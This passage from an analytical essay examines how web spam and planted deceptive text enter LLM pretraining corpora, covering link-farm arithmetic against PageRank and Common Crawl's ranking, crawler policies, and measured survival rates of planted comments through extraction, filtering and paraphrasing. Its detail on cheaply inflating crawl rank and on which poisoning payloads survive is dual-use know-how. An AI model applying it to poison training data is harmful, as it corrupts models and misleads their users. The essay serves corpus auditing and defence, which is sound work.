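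Other well-known figures have the same limitation. Invernizzi and colleagues found in 2016 that 11.7% of Google's top 100 results for luxury goods were cloaked, as were 4.9% of the advertisements they checked for health products and software. They chose terms that spammers often abuse so that they would fetch fewer harmless pages. This is a good way to collect examples of cloaking, but it leaves nothing to compare the rates with.

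Wadleigh, Drew and Moore, in *The E-Commerce Market for "Lemons"*, searched for 25 brands in 2014 and found that 32% of the results led to websites selling fakes. This is nearly three times the rate for luxury goods in the study by Invernizzi and colleagues, but it doesn't show that spam was more common. Wadleigh and colleagues counted counterfeit shops whether or not they used cloaking, and many of these shops show everyone the same page. Differences between studies can therefore reflect what the researchers counted as well as which searches they chose.

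### Spam in a general crawl

A random sample of pages avoids the problem of choosing searches for their risk, and is closer to what goes into a corpus. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) started with 105 million pages that MSN Search's crawler had collected in August 2004. They drew 17,168 English pages at random, inspected each one and labelled 13.8% of them as spam. This probably underestimates spam's share of the web at the time, because the crawler was biased towards well-connected pages and already avoided some spam. Longer pages were more often spam, so spam probably made up more than 13.8% of the text.

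Ntoulas and colleagues compared spam rates across website endings and languages, in separate samples, but not across subjects. About 70% of pages on websites ending in .biz were spam, compared with about 35% for .us and none for .edu, the ending used by American universities. Profit is unlikely to be the main reason for differences this large, because spammers can sell the same pills from a website with almost any ending. The more likely reasons are that few honest businesses chose .biz and that spammers can't easily register a .edu address.

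Differences in spam rates between languages are also hard to attribute to profit. About 25% of French pages and 22% of German pages were spam, both well above the figure for English, even though English-speaking customers were surely at least as attractive to spammers. Perhaps the French and German parts of the crawl contained fewer legitimate pages, or perhaps the crawler's spam detection worked better in English.

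Wang and colleagues found that spam was similarly concentrated by host. Blogspot, a free blogging service, accounted for about 22% of all the spam results they found, and 77% of the Blogspot results in their searches were spam. A spammer could open a blog there and abandon it when a search engine detected it. The researchers note that search engines couldn't simply block Blogspot, because it also hosted many legitimate blogs. The 77% figure applies only to searches that spammers targeted, and the rate for Blogspot as a whole was presumably much lower.

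### Motives other than money

Chellapilla and Chickering mention one kind of spammer who may not be after money. A "Google bomber" gets many pages to link to a target using an insulting phrase, so that a search for the phrase brings up the target. They believe non-financial motives are secondary, but their experiment couldn't test this because they labelled pages as spam or not without recording who stood to gain.

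Other research gives their belief some support. Researchers who trace search spam to its source usually find somebody making money, even when the search has nothing to do with shopping. Wang, Savage and Voelker describe a search for a television personality's Twitter account that led to a page selling fake antivirus software. The ad-filled websites that often appeared for trending news and science terms also existed to earn money. So a subject in which nobody sells anything can still attract a lot of commercial spam if many people search for it.

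The main weakness in this evidence is that the detection methods rely on signs of commerce. Moore and colleagues used advertisements as one of the signs of an ad-filled website. Wang and colleagues traced the path from spam pages to advertisers, a part of their method they called "follow the money". Cloaking detection finds pages that hide something from the search engine, such as a shop. A government spreading a false story can publish it openly, without advertisements, redirects or a second version of the page, and none of these methods would detect it. Moore and Edelman similarly sorted misspelled addresses into those with advertisements and those that sent visitors to another website, so an address hosting a political hoax would have remained unclassified.

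The belief that profit predicts spam may well be correct for commercial searches, but it remains untested for everything else. A fair test would take a random sample of deceptive pages, found without relying on signs of commerce, and ask people to judge who benefits from each. Judging this would be especially difficult for politics, because a misleading article that earns advertising money may also serve a party or a government.

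### How well monetizability predicts spam

Within search, monetizability is a weak predictor of spam. Chellapilla and Chickering found cloaking spam in about 6% of the results of popular queries and about 9.7% of the results of lucrative ones. By comparison, about 70% of the pages from .biz websites in the 2004 crawl were spam of various kinds.

The relationship between profit and spam varies in strength and even direction depending on what is compared. For single queries, one comparison shows a 1.6-fold difference in the predicted direction, while another, of trending terms, shows a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Price, popularity and subject together explained only about 14% of the variation in ad-filled results for the trending terms. For websites, the domain ending and the host predicted spam much better than any measure of money that researchers have tested. For whole subjects,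 which matter most to someone checking a corpus, higher prices went with more typosquatting across 15 categories but with fewer ad-filled results across 27.

Click price is an imperfect measure of profit, so spammers may still be seeking profit even though these results conflict. Popularity, honest competition, advertising bans and closer policing of expensive searches all affect the comparison, which makes the effect of profit hard to isolate.

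A better experiment would draw queries at random from the whole range of prices, including queries that earn nothing, and compare queries that are equally popular. The people labelling the results would not know the price of each query. The experiment would also record how many honest websites compete for each query. The measurement would need to be repeated with current search results, because the studies described here use data from between 2004 and 2016, before language models made it cheap to write spam about almost anything.

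These results are a good reason not to forecast corruption by domain from click price alone. Ranking by click price would put finance first, but finance had the least spam of the ten categories that Wang and colleagues compared and was well below average among trending terms. The scorecard does better because it ranks finance below gambling, pornography and health. Its low ranking for astronomy is less certain, given how often ad-filled websites appeared for trending science terms. But those terms were in the news at the time, and spammers who chase trends will write about a comet while it is in the news and ignore the rest of astronomy.

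## Estimating which spam reaches the training corpus

A subject with a lot of spam in its search results may have little in a corpus, or the reverse, because corpus builders choose pages differently from search engines. A page doesn't need a high search rank to enter a corpus, but a crawler has to select it, the saved copy has to contain the deceptive text, and that text has to survive extraction and filtering. The inclusion probability is the chance that all of this happens:

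*inclusion probability = chance of selection × chance of capture × chance of surviving curation*

Each chance applies only to pages that got through the stage before.

### What a link farm gains under PageRank

Crawlers find links to far more websites than they visit. The February 2026 crawl has pages from 37.1 million websites, while the accompanying map of links covers 134.2 million (Vaughan, 2026, *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*). Crawlers often use links to select pages, so a link farm built to mislead a search engine might also mislead a crawler.

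Google's founders invented PageRank, the best-known way of scoring pages by their links. It models a person who follows a random link on the current page with probability *c*, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random one of the web's *N* pages. A page's PageRank is roughly the share of time this person spends on it, so the average page scores 1/*N*.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much a farm can add. Suppose that a spammer has one target page and *k* farm pages. Every farm page links only to the target, the target links back to every farm page, and nobody else links to any of them. The scores are then:

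*target = (1 − c)/N + c × k × farm page*

*farm page = (1 − c)/N + c × target ÷ k*

The first term in each line comes from random jumps. The second comes from links: each farm page passes its whole score to the target, reduced by *c*, and the target divides its own score among the *k* farm pages. Substituting the second line into the first gives:

*target = (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N + c² × target*

Moving the last term to the left leaves (1 − c²) × target on that side. Since 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c), the factor (1 − c) cancels:

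*target = (1 + ck) ÷ ((1 + c)N)*

With *c* = 0.85 and *k* = 1,000, the target scores 851 ÷ 1.85, or about 460 times as much as the average page. Much of this comes from the target's links back to the farm. If it had no outgoing links, it would score only about 128 times the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

Spammers can raise a target page's score further with links from outside their own farms. One outside link that passes on 100 times the average page's score adds as much as 667 extra farm pages. If two spammers with 1,000 farm pages each have their targets link to each other instead of back to the farms, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average.

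### How Common Crawl ranks websites

Common Crawl used PageRank in its first crawler, from 2008 to 2012. According to slides by one of its engineers, Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, the archive then relied on addresses donated by a search engine called blekko, and since 2017 it has ranked websites by harmonic centrality. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define this measure by distance:

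*harmonic centrality of a website = sum of 1 ÷ (links on the shortest path to it), over all other websites*

A website that links directly to the target adds 1 to the target's score. A website two links away adds a half, and one with no path to the target adds nothing.

Suppose the spammer now has 1,000 farm websites, all linking to a target website. Together they add 1,000 to its score. Common Crawl's link map for May to July 2026 contains 118.0 million websites, of which 30.0 million form a core where every website can reach every other by following links. A single link from anywhere in the core therefore connects the target to 30 million websites. Assuming these are four links away on average, they add at least 7.5 million to the target's score. The farm's 1,000 increases that 7.5 million by about 0.013%.

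Common Crawl uses the order of the scores, so a small gain could move a website up many places if many others had nearly equal scores. But even if 50 million websites were spread evenly over a range of ten million points, an extra 1,000 points would lift the target by only 5,000 places. Common Crawl says harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate with link farms than PageRank is. It doesn't publish a test of this, but the arithmetic supports it. The ranking also counts each registered website as one unit, so a spammer can't enlarge the farm just by adding pages.

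The measure is less good at keeping spam near the bottom, because one link from a hacked website in the core can give a whole farm a middling rank. If that link goes to the target, and the target links to all 1,000 farm websites, each of them is on average five links from the core and scores about six million, which is 80% of the target's score.

Even a website with a very low rank can enter the archive. Nagel explains that a website's rank determines how many of its URLs the crawler may consider. In 2022 the limit was 35 million for the top websites and 1,000 for those ranked below 64 million or not seen before. A farm of 1,000 of the lowest-ranked websites could therefore offer the crawler a million pages. At the bulk prices that Levchenko and colleagues found, the domain names for such a farm might cost less than $1,000.

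In October 2017, Common Crawl's crawler ran into a group of linked spam websites and collected 56 million pages from 70,000 of them. These pages made up 1.5% of that crawl and linked to 2.5 billion subdomains (separately named parts of a website). Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits on each website and by blocking the worst groups of spam sites. It doesn't try to remove all spam because, as Nagel points out, spam is part of the web.

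To find such groups, Common Crawl looks for websites with a low rank and a surprisingly large number of subdomains or outgoing links. One website in Nagel's example, with a meaningless name, ranked about 34 millionth and had 993,576 subdomains. The blogging service Blogspot had over five million, but the rule doesn't flag it because it ranked 24th. The rule can therefore miss spam on Blogspot, which hosted over a fifth of the spam that Wang and colleagues found in their searches. Spammers benefit from the host's rank whether they open a free blog or hack a school's website.

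Common Crawl's preference for new pages may also help spammers. Nagel explained how the crawler chooses addresses in a reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. It starts with a score based partly on links, then adds a little for each day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched it. It subtracts a little for each day since it last saw a link to the page, and drops addresses whose total is too low. Common Crawl (2026) confirms that the crawler visits unchanging pages less and less often to concentrate on new and changing ones. A spammer who publishes hundreds of new pages a day gives it plenty to fetch, but it may rarely revisit a botany society's plant descriptions, which can stay the same for years. Earlier crawls will usually contain the descriptions, though, so this matters less for a corpus made from many crawls.

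Crawl speed also limits how many pages are collected from large honest websites. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so it could fetch at most about 242,000 pages from one host in a two-week crawl. Common Crawl acknowledges that highly ranked websites tend to be underrepresented, both because of this delay and because some refuse its crawler. The delay barely affects a spammer whose pages are spread over thousands of hosts.

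Marketing specialists have started to study these rankings. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, describes a free tool that lets them look up the rank of about 18 million websites. He says that one link from a well-connected website can raise a website's rank more than dozens of links from isolated ones, which agrees with the calculation above. He also argues that crawling a website more often increases its share of training data. That is plausible for new pages, but corpus builders delete most repeated captures of the same page.

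### Starting from trusted websites

TrustRank is a defence that makes the size of a link farm irrelevant. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) based it on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. A person first picks some trustworthy websites, called seeds. The program then calculates PageRank, but with random jumps leading only to seeds. Trust spreads from the seeds through links and weakens with each step.

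In the farm equations, this change removes the term (1 − c)/N from both lines, because nobody jumps to the target or the farm pages any more. If outside links bring in an amount of trust *T*, the target's score becomes:

*target = cT ÷ (1 − c²)*

The number of farm pages, *k*, has disappeared. A farm with a million pages and no links from outside scores zero.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million websites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled by August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ranked websites by how much of the web their links led to. The top of the list was full of spam because spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers therefore removed websites that the major directories didn't list. They checked 1,250 of the remaining websites by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, government or company.

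The researchers then sorted all 31 million websites into 20 groups by PageRank, sorted them again by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, and inspected a sample. Almost 20% of the websites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups had practically none. One researcher did all the labelling, which could have introduced some bias, but the difference is large.

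Keeping only the top ten TrustRank groups would have preserved just 55% of the good websites in the sample, and 14% of what remained would still have been spam. The method also gives a score of zero to the 13 million websites that no other website linked to. This matters little to a search engine, which would seldom show them anyway, but a corpus builder may want the text of those that aren't spam.

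The choice of seeds can also distort a comparison between knowledge domains. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, showed that subjects with more seeds receive more trust. If the seeds include many sports websites and few about image processing, a spam page that gains a link from a sports website through deception may outrank a legitimate page about image processing. Wu and colleagues calculated trust separately for each subject and then combined the scores, which reduced the spam among top-ranked websites by up to 43.1% compared with ordinary TrustRank.

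Common Crawl's software can calculate TrustRank, but Nagel has found TrustRank hard to use. Replying to Bertasi (2025) in *Page Rank in 2025*, he wrote that the method needs a very clean list of seeds, but large, reputable websites often contain links to spam. The opposite method spreads distrust from known spam websites, but these websites soon disappear, so last month's list may be useless.

### What the crawler receives

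The version of a cloaked page that enters the archive depends on which crawlers the spammer checks for. Common Crawl's crawler is easy to recognise by its name, so a spammer who shows special text to every known crawler will show it to Common Crawl too. A spammer who cares only about Google may check only for Google's crawler, in which case Common Crawl receives the page ordinary visitors see.

Which version of a cloaked page enters the archive affects what filters must handle later. The crawler's version might be stuffed with search terms, while the visitor's version might be a shop with a few words beside each picture. Studies of cloaking compare what browsers and search engines' crawlers receive, so they don't show which version usually enters the archive.

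Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, so it misses any changes those scripts would make in a browser. If a page contains an article about aspirin and a script that immediately sends the visitor to a pharmacy, the archive saves the article. Spammers also hide text by giving it the same colour as the background, as Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe in their spam taxonomy. This text is still in the page's code, so an extraction program may keep it.

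### What honest publishers withhold

Publishers can keep their pages out of Common Crawl's archive through robots.txt, a file that lists what each crawler may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl obeys it. In Nagel's example, the German newspaper *Die Zeit* asks one company's crawler to stay off the site completely and asks crawlers in general not to fetch certain pages, including readers' comment threads.

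Many publishers now refuse crawlers that collect training data. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, estimated that new restrictions of this kind from 2023 to 2024 covered at least 5% of the tokens in C4. For the most important and actively maintained websites in C4, the share was at least 28%. C4 uses a crawl from 2019, so the restrictions don't remove anything from it, but they would reduce what a new corpus could collect from the same websites.

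When publishers refuse a crawler, the corruption rate can rise without any new spam. Suppose a knowledge domain has 900 honest pages and 100 corrupted ones, a rate of 10%. If publishers withdraw 28% of the honest pages and spammers withdraw nothing, 648 honest pages remain and the rate rises to 13.4%. Spammers who want to influence models have no reason to refuse the crawler, and those who only want customers have little. The effect will be greatest in knowledge domains where professional publishers write most of the honest text. Honest websites that a newspaper links to could also lose some of their rank when the newspaper refuses, because the crawler can't read links on pages it may not fetch.

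### How much planted text survives

The most complete estimate of an inclusion probability is for comments. Many blogs and news websites let anyone comment on an article, so a deceiver can place text on a page without owning it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces such text through the processing used for Dolma 3. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies the share of pages on which an outsider can place text, the share of this text that extraction keeps, and the share that then survives filtering.

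They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they edited only their own copies of the pages, replacing the existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then had to pass rules on matters such as length and repetition, an English-language check, and a quality filter. Removing duplicates made no difference. The table applies the measured shares to 10,000 crawled pages.

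| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Extraction keeps the planted text | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, and the figure for the whole chain is 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect their argument.

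The 0.13% figure is the chance for a random page in the crawl, and most pages have no comments. For a page with comments, the chance is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. It is probably higher if the page is also in English, because the language filter removed more than half of the pages it checked. Someone planning to mislead an English-language model would target such pages rather than choose at random.

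Other evidence suggests a lower figure. Graf and colleagues found in a larger count that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. If deceivers could use only those pages, the overall estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Some websites also have defences against automated comments that don't show in a saved page, and moderators may delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

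Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. However, the 0.13% figure is an upper limit that would apply only if someone had commented on every available page in the crawl. It is also a share of the crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's figure is a share of a collection that the Olmo team had already processed.

The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues don't regard as significant. This is probably because the filters judge a document as a whole, so the article above a short comment helps it pass. In one trial, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed easily. The researchers also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds,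 using feedback on which ones had passed. The rewritten comments didn't pass significantly more often, which also suggests that the page matters more than the comment.

### Why advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising spaces on 330,567 archived pages, although anyone can buy advertisements and they seem an even easier way to put text on other people's pages. About 93% of the spaces were empty, because an advertising network fills them by running a script when somebody opens the page.

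The researchers then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the spaces now filled up, but 76% held a separate frame whose content the crawler couldn't read as part of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, which consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, with nothing written by advertisers.

This result helps in interpreting click prices. A high price for "car insurance" doesn't put insurers' advertisements into a corpus. It can affect the corpus only indirectly, because people can earn money by writing pages to carry those advertisements. The study also left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, because the website's owner controls them. An extraction program processes a page written to praise a slimming capsule for a commission as ordinary text.

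### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps false claims

Some builders also have a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove planted text. They split pages that had passed all the filters into paragraphs and had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

How often text survived paraphrasing depended on what kind it was. Strings of random characters, which an attacker might use to make a model produce nonsense, survived in 1.2% of the documents, and text designed to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. But claims that one company or product was better than another, such as that pilots prefer Boeing to Airbus, survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves a claim whether or not it is true.

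The 0.13% estimate does not account for rewriting. If a builder rewrote every page, the estimate would fall to about 0.09% for a claim of this kind and to under 0.002% for random characters. Rewriting might also make the surviving claims harder to find, because it would give a boastful comment the neutral tone of an encyclopedia.

All these figures come from simulations. Graf and colleagues tested posting comments only on their own copies of the blogging software WordPress. They used one set of filters, and other filters could keep many more or many fewer comments. They also relied on Common Crawl's archive, whereas large AI companies run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages and run scripts. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted comments and found that the comments shifted the models' preferences, but the inclusion estimate doesn't depend on that result.

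### From incentive to corruption rate

To predict how much deceptive text reaches a corpus, we have to multiply the incentive score by that text's chance of survival. The corruption rate also depends on how well honest text survives.

The corpus has a different proportion of corrupted pages from the web only if filters remove different shares of corrupted and honest pages, however many pages they discard in total. The invented example below compares a knowledge domain full of crude spam with one where deceptive pages are fewer but better written.

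| Invented example, from 10,000 pages | Gambling | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pages on the web | 4,000 (40%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Share of corrupted pages that survive | 0.5% | 3% |
| Share of honest pages that survive | 4% | 4% |
| Corrupted pages in the corpus | 20 | 45 |
| Honest pages in the corpus | 240 | 340 |
| Corruption rate in the corpus | 7.7% | 11.7% |

Gambling has far more spam on the web than health, but health has the higher corruption rate in the corpus because corrupted health pages are six times as likely to reach it.

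Fluent deception probably survives filtering better than crude spam. A page that repeats "online casino bonus" 80 times would break several filtering rules, while a well-written article by an invented doctor may break none. The article also resembles the helpful answers that the Olmo 3 filter scores highly. The rewriting test shows a similar difference, though it compared kinds of text planted in otherwise normal pages, not whole pages of spam.

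The size of the difference is unknown. A comment can pass the filters because of the article above it, but a spam page has to pass on its own text, so the 5.5% that Graf and colleagues measured may not apply to spam pages. Researchers could measure the difference without placing anything on the web by collecting archived pages on several subjects, labeling each as corrupted or honest, running them all through an openly available set of filters, and comparing the two survival rates within each subject.

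The ranking in a finished corpus should differ from the scorecard's. Gambling and pornography should fall, because blocklists and spam rules target them and much of their spam is crude. Health should rise to first place, since sellers of cures can write persuasive articles. Politics should also rise, perhaps above finance, because a government or campaign can pay for articles that read like ordinary news and gains little from stuffing them with keywords.

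## Auditing a corpus for corruption by knowledge domain

The forecasts so far rest on old evidence about spam and on rough estimates of how much of it survives filtering. Checking them requires counting the deceptive pages in a finished corpus, subject by subject. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a count. Existing audits look for harmful text, junk or particular phrases, and none ranks knowledge domains by deception. The methods for such a count already exist, and most of the work is reading pages.

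### Sorting and sampling

An auditor first has to sort documents by subject. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined the 24 topics that the Olmo team used. In *Organize the Web*, they had language models label a million web pages by these definitions, then trained a much smaller model to copy the labels. The small model agrees with the best large model on 93.5% of pages overall and on 87.1% in its worst topic. These figures exclude the 14% of pages that the large model labeled with low confidence.

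The topics need some changes before they suit an audit of deception. Gambling is filed under Games, so an auditor who kept that definition would average casino spam with pages about chess. Misfiled pages can also distort the corruption rates measured for control topics. Suppose that 0.2% of science pages are corrupted, but 5% of the pages filed under science are about health, and 5% of those health pages are corrupted. The measured rate for science then more than doubles, to 0.44%.

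Next, the auditor draws pages at random within each topic. The number needed depends on the expected rate, *p*, and the acceptable margin of error, *d*:

*pages needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

To measure a corruption rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the auditor needs to check 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005², or about 3,000 pages. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that about 95 in 100 such samples would give a rate within that margin of the true one. The size of the topic makes almost no difference to the number of pages needed. For 24 topics the total is about 72,000 pages, which would take one person 2,400 hours at two minutes each.

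Samples of this size can distinguish a topic with a 2% corruption rate from one with 3%, but not reliably from one with 2.5%. In a control topic with a rate of 0.2%, the labellers would find only about six corrupted pages.

### Labelling by written rules

Labellers have to infer intent, so they need written rules about what counts as a sign of it. An affiliate link beside a false claim is an obvious sign, but rules that required one would miss political deception. The rules should also accept signs like an invented expert, or the same article published under several authors' names. Labellers should see the original page as well as the extracted text, because extraction usually removes the links. They should also receive pages from all topics in mixed order and not know the incentive scores.

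A small change to an audit's rule can greatly change how many pages it flags. When Luccioni and Viviano searched Common Crawl for terms from a hate speech list, 17.8% of pages contained at least one term, but only 1.2% contained ten or more.

Having two people label the same pages shows how clear the labelling rules are. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had two experts independently label 491 web pages for harmful content. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement about deception would probably be lower, since an expert can recognise pornography at a glance but may have to research a claim about a supplement.

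### Correcting for labelling errors

A language model can label pages far more cheaply than people can. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents. At that rate, labeling 72,000 documents would cost about $250. They used 400-character excerpts, which are too short for judging deception, but labeling whole pages would still cost much less than paying people for 2,400 hours of work.

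The auditor then has to correct for the model's mistakes. Suppose the model catches 80% of corrupted pages, clears 99% of honest ones, and flags 2% of the pages in a topic. Its false alarm rate is 1%, and the true rate is:

*true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

This gives (2% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 pages, about 127 are corrupted, and the model catches 101 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,873 uncorrupted pages. About half of the flagged pages are uncorrupted because such pages are much more common.

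The estimated corruption rate is very sensitive to the model's false alarm rate. If the model clears 98.5% of honest pages, the true corruption rate is only 0.6%, and if it clears 99.5%, the true rate is 1.9%. To know the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the auditor would need to check about 1,500 honest pages by hand in each topic. Pages that warn about quack cures use many of the same words as pages that sell them, so a model may raise more false alarms in health than in astronomy. If two topics both have a true rate of 1.3%, but the model clears 99% of honest pages in one and 98% in the other, it will flag 2% of the first and 3% of the second. An auditor who assumed the same error rates for both would wrongly conclude that the second topic is more corrupted.

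Error rates from another test are a poor substitute for rates measured on the corpus itself. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that a fake-news classifier, tested on subjects absent from its training data, still ranked fake articles above real ones almost perfectly, but about 30% of the articles it marked as fake were real. A test can also overstate errors. Mendu and colleagues filled their test set with difficult pages, and judging by its published accuracy, their labelling method wrongly flagged perhaps 6% of the non-toxic ones. The rate must be lower on ordinary pages, because the method flagged only 4.1% of a million random pages from Common Crawl.

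A safer method is to have people check every flagged page and a random sample of the others. In the example, they could read the 200 flagged pages and 1,000 of the remaining 9,800. This would estimate the true rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A plain random sample would need about 3,000 pages for the same precision.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a more efficient way to combine human and LLM labels, which lets an auditor check results as they arrive and stop once the estimate is precise enough. In a test on news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the reduction in labels could be quite different at a rate of 2%.

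### Testing the forecast

Once the auditor has a corrected rate for each topic, the simplest test is a rank correlation between these rates and the incentive scores. The auditor ranks the 24 topics by each measure, squares the difference between each topic's two ranks, and adds up the squares:

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squares ÷ (24 × (24² − 1))*

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1. Unrelated rankings give a sum of squares of about 2,300 on average, which is a correlation of about 0, but chance can easily move the correlation up or down. With 24 topics, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.4, equivalent to a sum of squares below about 1,370, to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Unrelated rankings would produce a result that extreme only one time in 20. The earlier scorecard has only seven domains, so it would need a correlation of nearly 0.8.

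Even with 24 topics, the audit would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about half the time, and errors in the measured rates would make it harder still to find. The audit would also struggle to show which of two forecasts was better, such as one based on the scorecard and one based on click prices. With 100 narrower subjects, the threshold for detecting a correlation would fall to about 0.2, and gambling and chess would be in separate categories. Labelling 3,000 pages per subject would then require 300,000 pages in total, so it would probably be better to label fewer pages and accept a less precise rate for each subject.

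### Other causes of a high rate

A topic can also have a high corruption rate for reasons that have little to do with profit. Šuppa and colleagues give an example from the Slovak part of FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual successor to FineWeb. They had an AI agent explore 26.5 million documents and write simple tests for any systematic defects it found. The largest defect was a content farm of 1.4 million machine-generated documents, spread over 2,851 hosts on Firebase, a free Google hosting service. It made up 5.3% of the documents and, because its pages were long, 12.3% of the words.

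A native speaker who didn't know where the documents came from judged 14 of 19 from the farm defective, compared with 2 of 25 chosen at random. The speaker was looking for junk and text in the wrong language, so these figures don't measure how much of the farm was deceptive.

The farm was almost absent before 2022 but accounted for 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in early 2023. Pornographic spam peaked in 2020 and then faded. Audits of the 2020 and 2023 crawls would therefore produce very different results. If a farm this large wrote about only one subject, a single operator could put that subject at the top of the ranking, so an auditor should calculate each rate with and without the largest farm.

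An auditor can control for language, crawl date and filtering stage fairly easily by comparing topics within subsets that match on all three. The auditor should also record page length, since filters discard very short pages and long ones give labellers more evidence. The amount of honest text in each topic should be recorded as well, because a topic's corruption rate can rise when reputable publishers block the crawler.

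Host type is harder to adjust for. Free hosting attracts spam on every subject, which is a reason to compare topics on the same kind of host. But spammers may choose free hosts because using them is profitable, so adjusting for host type could also remove part of the effect of profit. The auditor should report the correlation with and without this adjustment.

### Gambling and pornography in GPT-4o's vocabulary

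OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's training data secret, so *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) audits it through the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses. Developers make a vocabulary by running a program on a large sample of text before they train the model.

Byte-pair encoding is the usual method for building a tokenizer's vocabulary. The program starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase therefore becomes a token only if it is very common in the sample text. In English, the program normally splits the text at spaces first, so "online casino" can't become a single token, but written Chinese has no spaces between words, so whole phrases can become tokens.

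GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of at least three characters. Twelve native speakers sorted them into categories, searching Google when the meaning was unclear. One token that translates as "green grass", for example, is the name of pornographic software. The speakers classed 27.7% of the tokens as online gambling and 13.2% as adult content. They considered 46.6% polluted in total, including tokens for unofficial game servers, video sites, and odd or meaningless phrases.

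The order of the tokens also gives a rough idea of how common each phrase was, because the program creates tokens for the most frequent phrases first. Zhang and colleagues worked out the relationship between order and frequency from four open corpora and tested it on mC4, a multilingual relative of C4. They estimated that polluted phrases made up 3.13% of the Chinese text, while a direct count gave 2.14%. These figures apply only to mC4 and cover only the phrases themselves, so the pages that contain them must make up a larger share of the text.

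Researchers estimated that pages related to one pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, a figure only OpenAI could check. To test the estimate, they added such pages to the Pile, an open corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary from it. Her name became token number 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The test is weaker than it looks because the Pile is mostly English, while the estimate is a share of Chinese text.

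These results fit the idea that people use spam to promote lucrative trades they can't advertise normally. Gambling and pornography are both such trades, and gambling is also illegal in mainland China, where offshore casinos look for customers. Gambling and pornography are also the top two domains on the scorecard, in the same order.

The study is much weaker evidence about other subjects. None of its categories covered health or finance, so the labellers had no way to record a false cure. Byte-pair encoding also favours repeated text. Zhang and colleagues show a Chinese news page from mC4 that is mostly normal but has gambling text at the top and bottom, with one lottery phrase appearing 67 times. Repetition like this can easily turn a phrase into a token, but a false claim about a supplement, written in a thousand different ways, would not add a token to the vocabulary. A topic classifier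 would probably label the hijacked page as news, so an audit by topic could miss the connection with gambling.

The categories also describe a phrase's topic, not whether anyone used it to deceive. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained to find polluted tokens in other vocabularies classed "sexual disease" as adult content. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) extends the approach to open Chinese corpora, including OSCAR and HPLT. It finds many lottery and pornography phrases, but its examples of video phrases from another corpus, ROOTS, include "UN Web TV".

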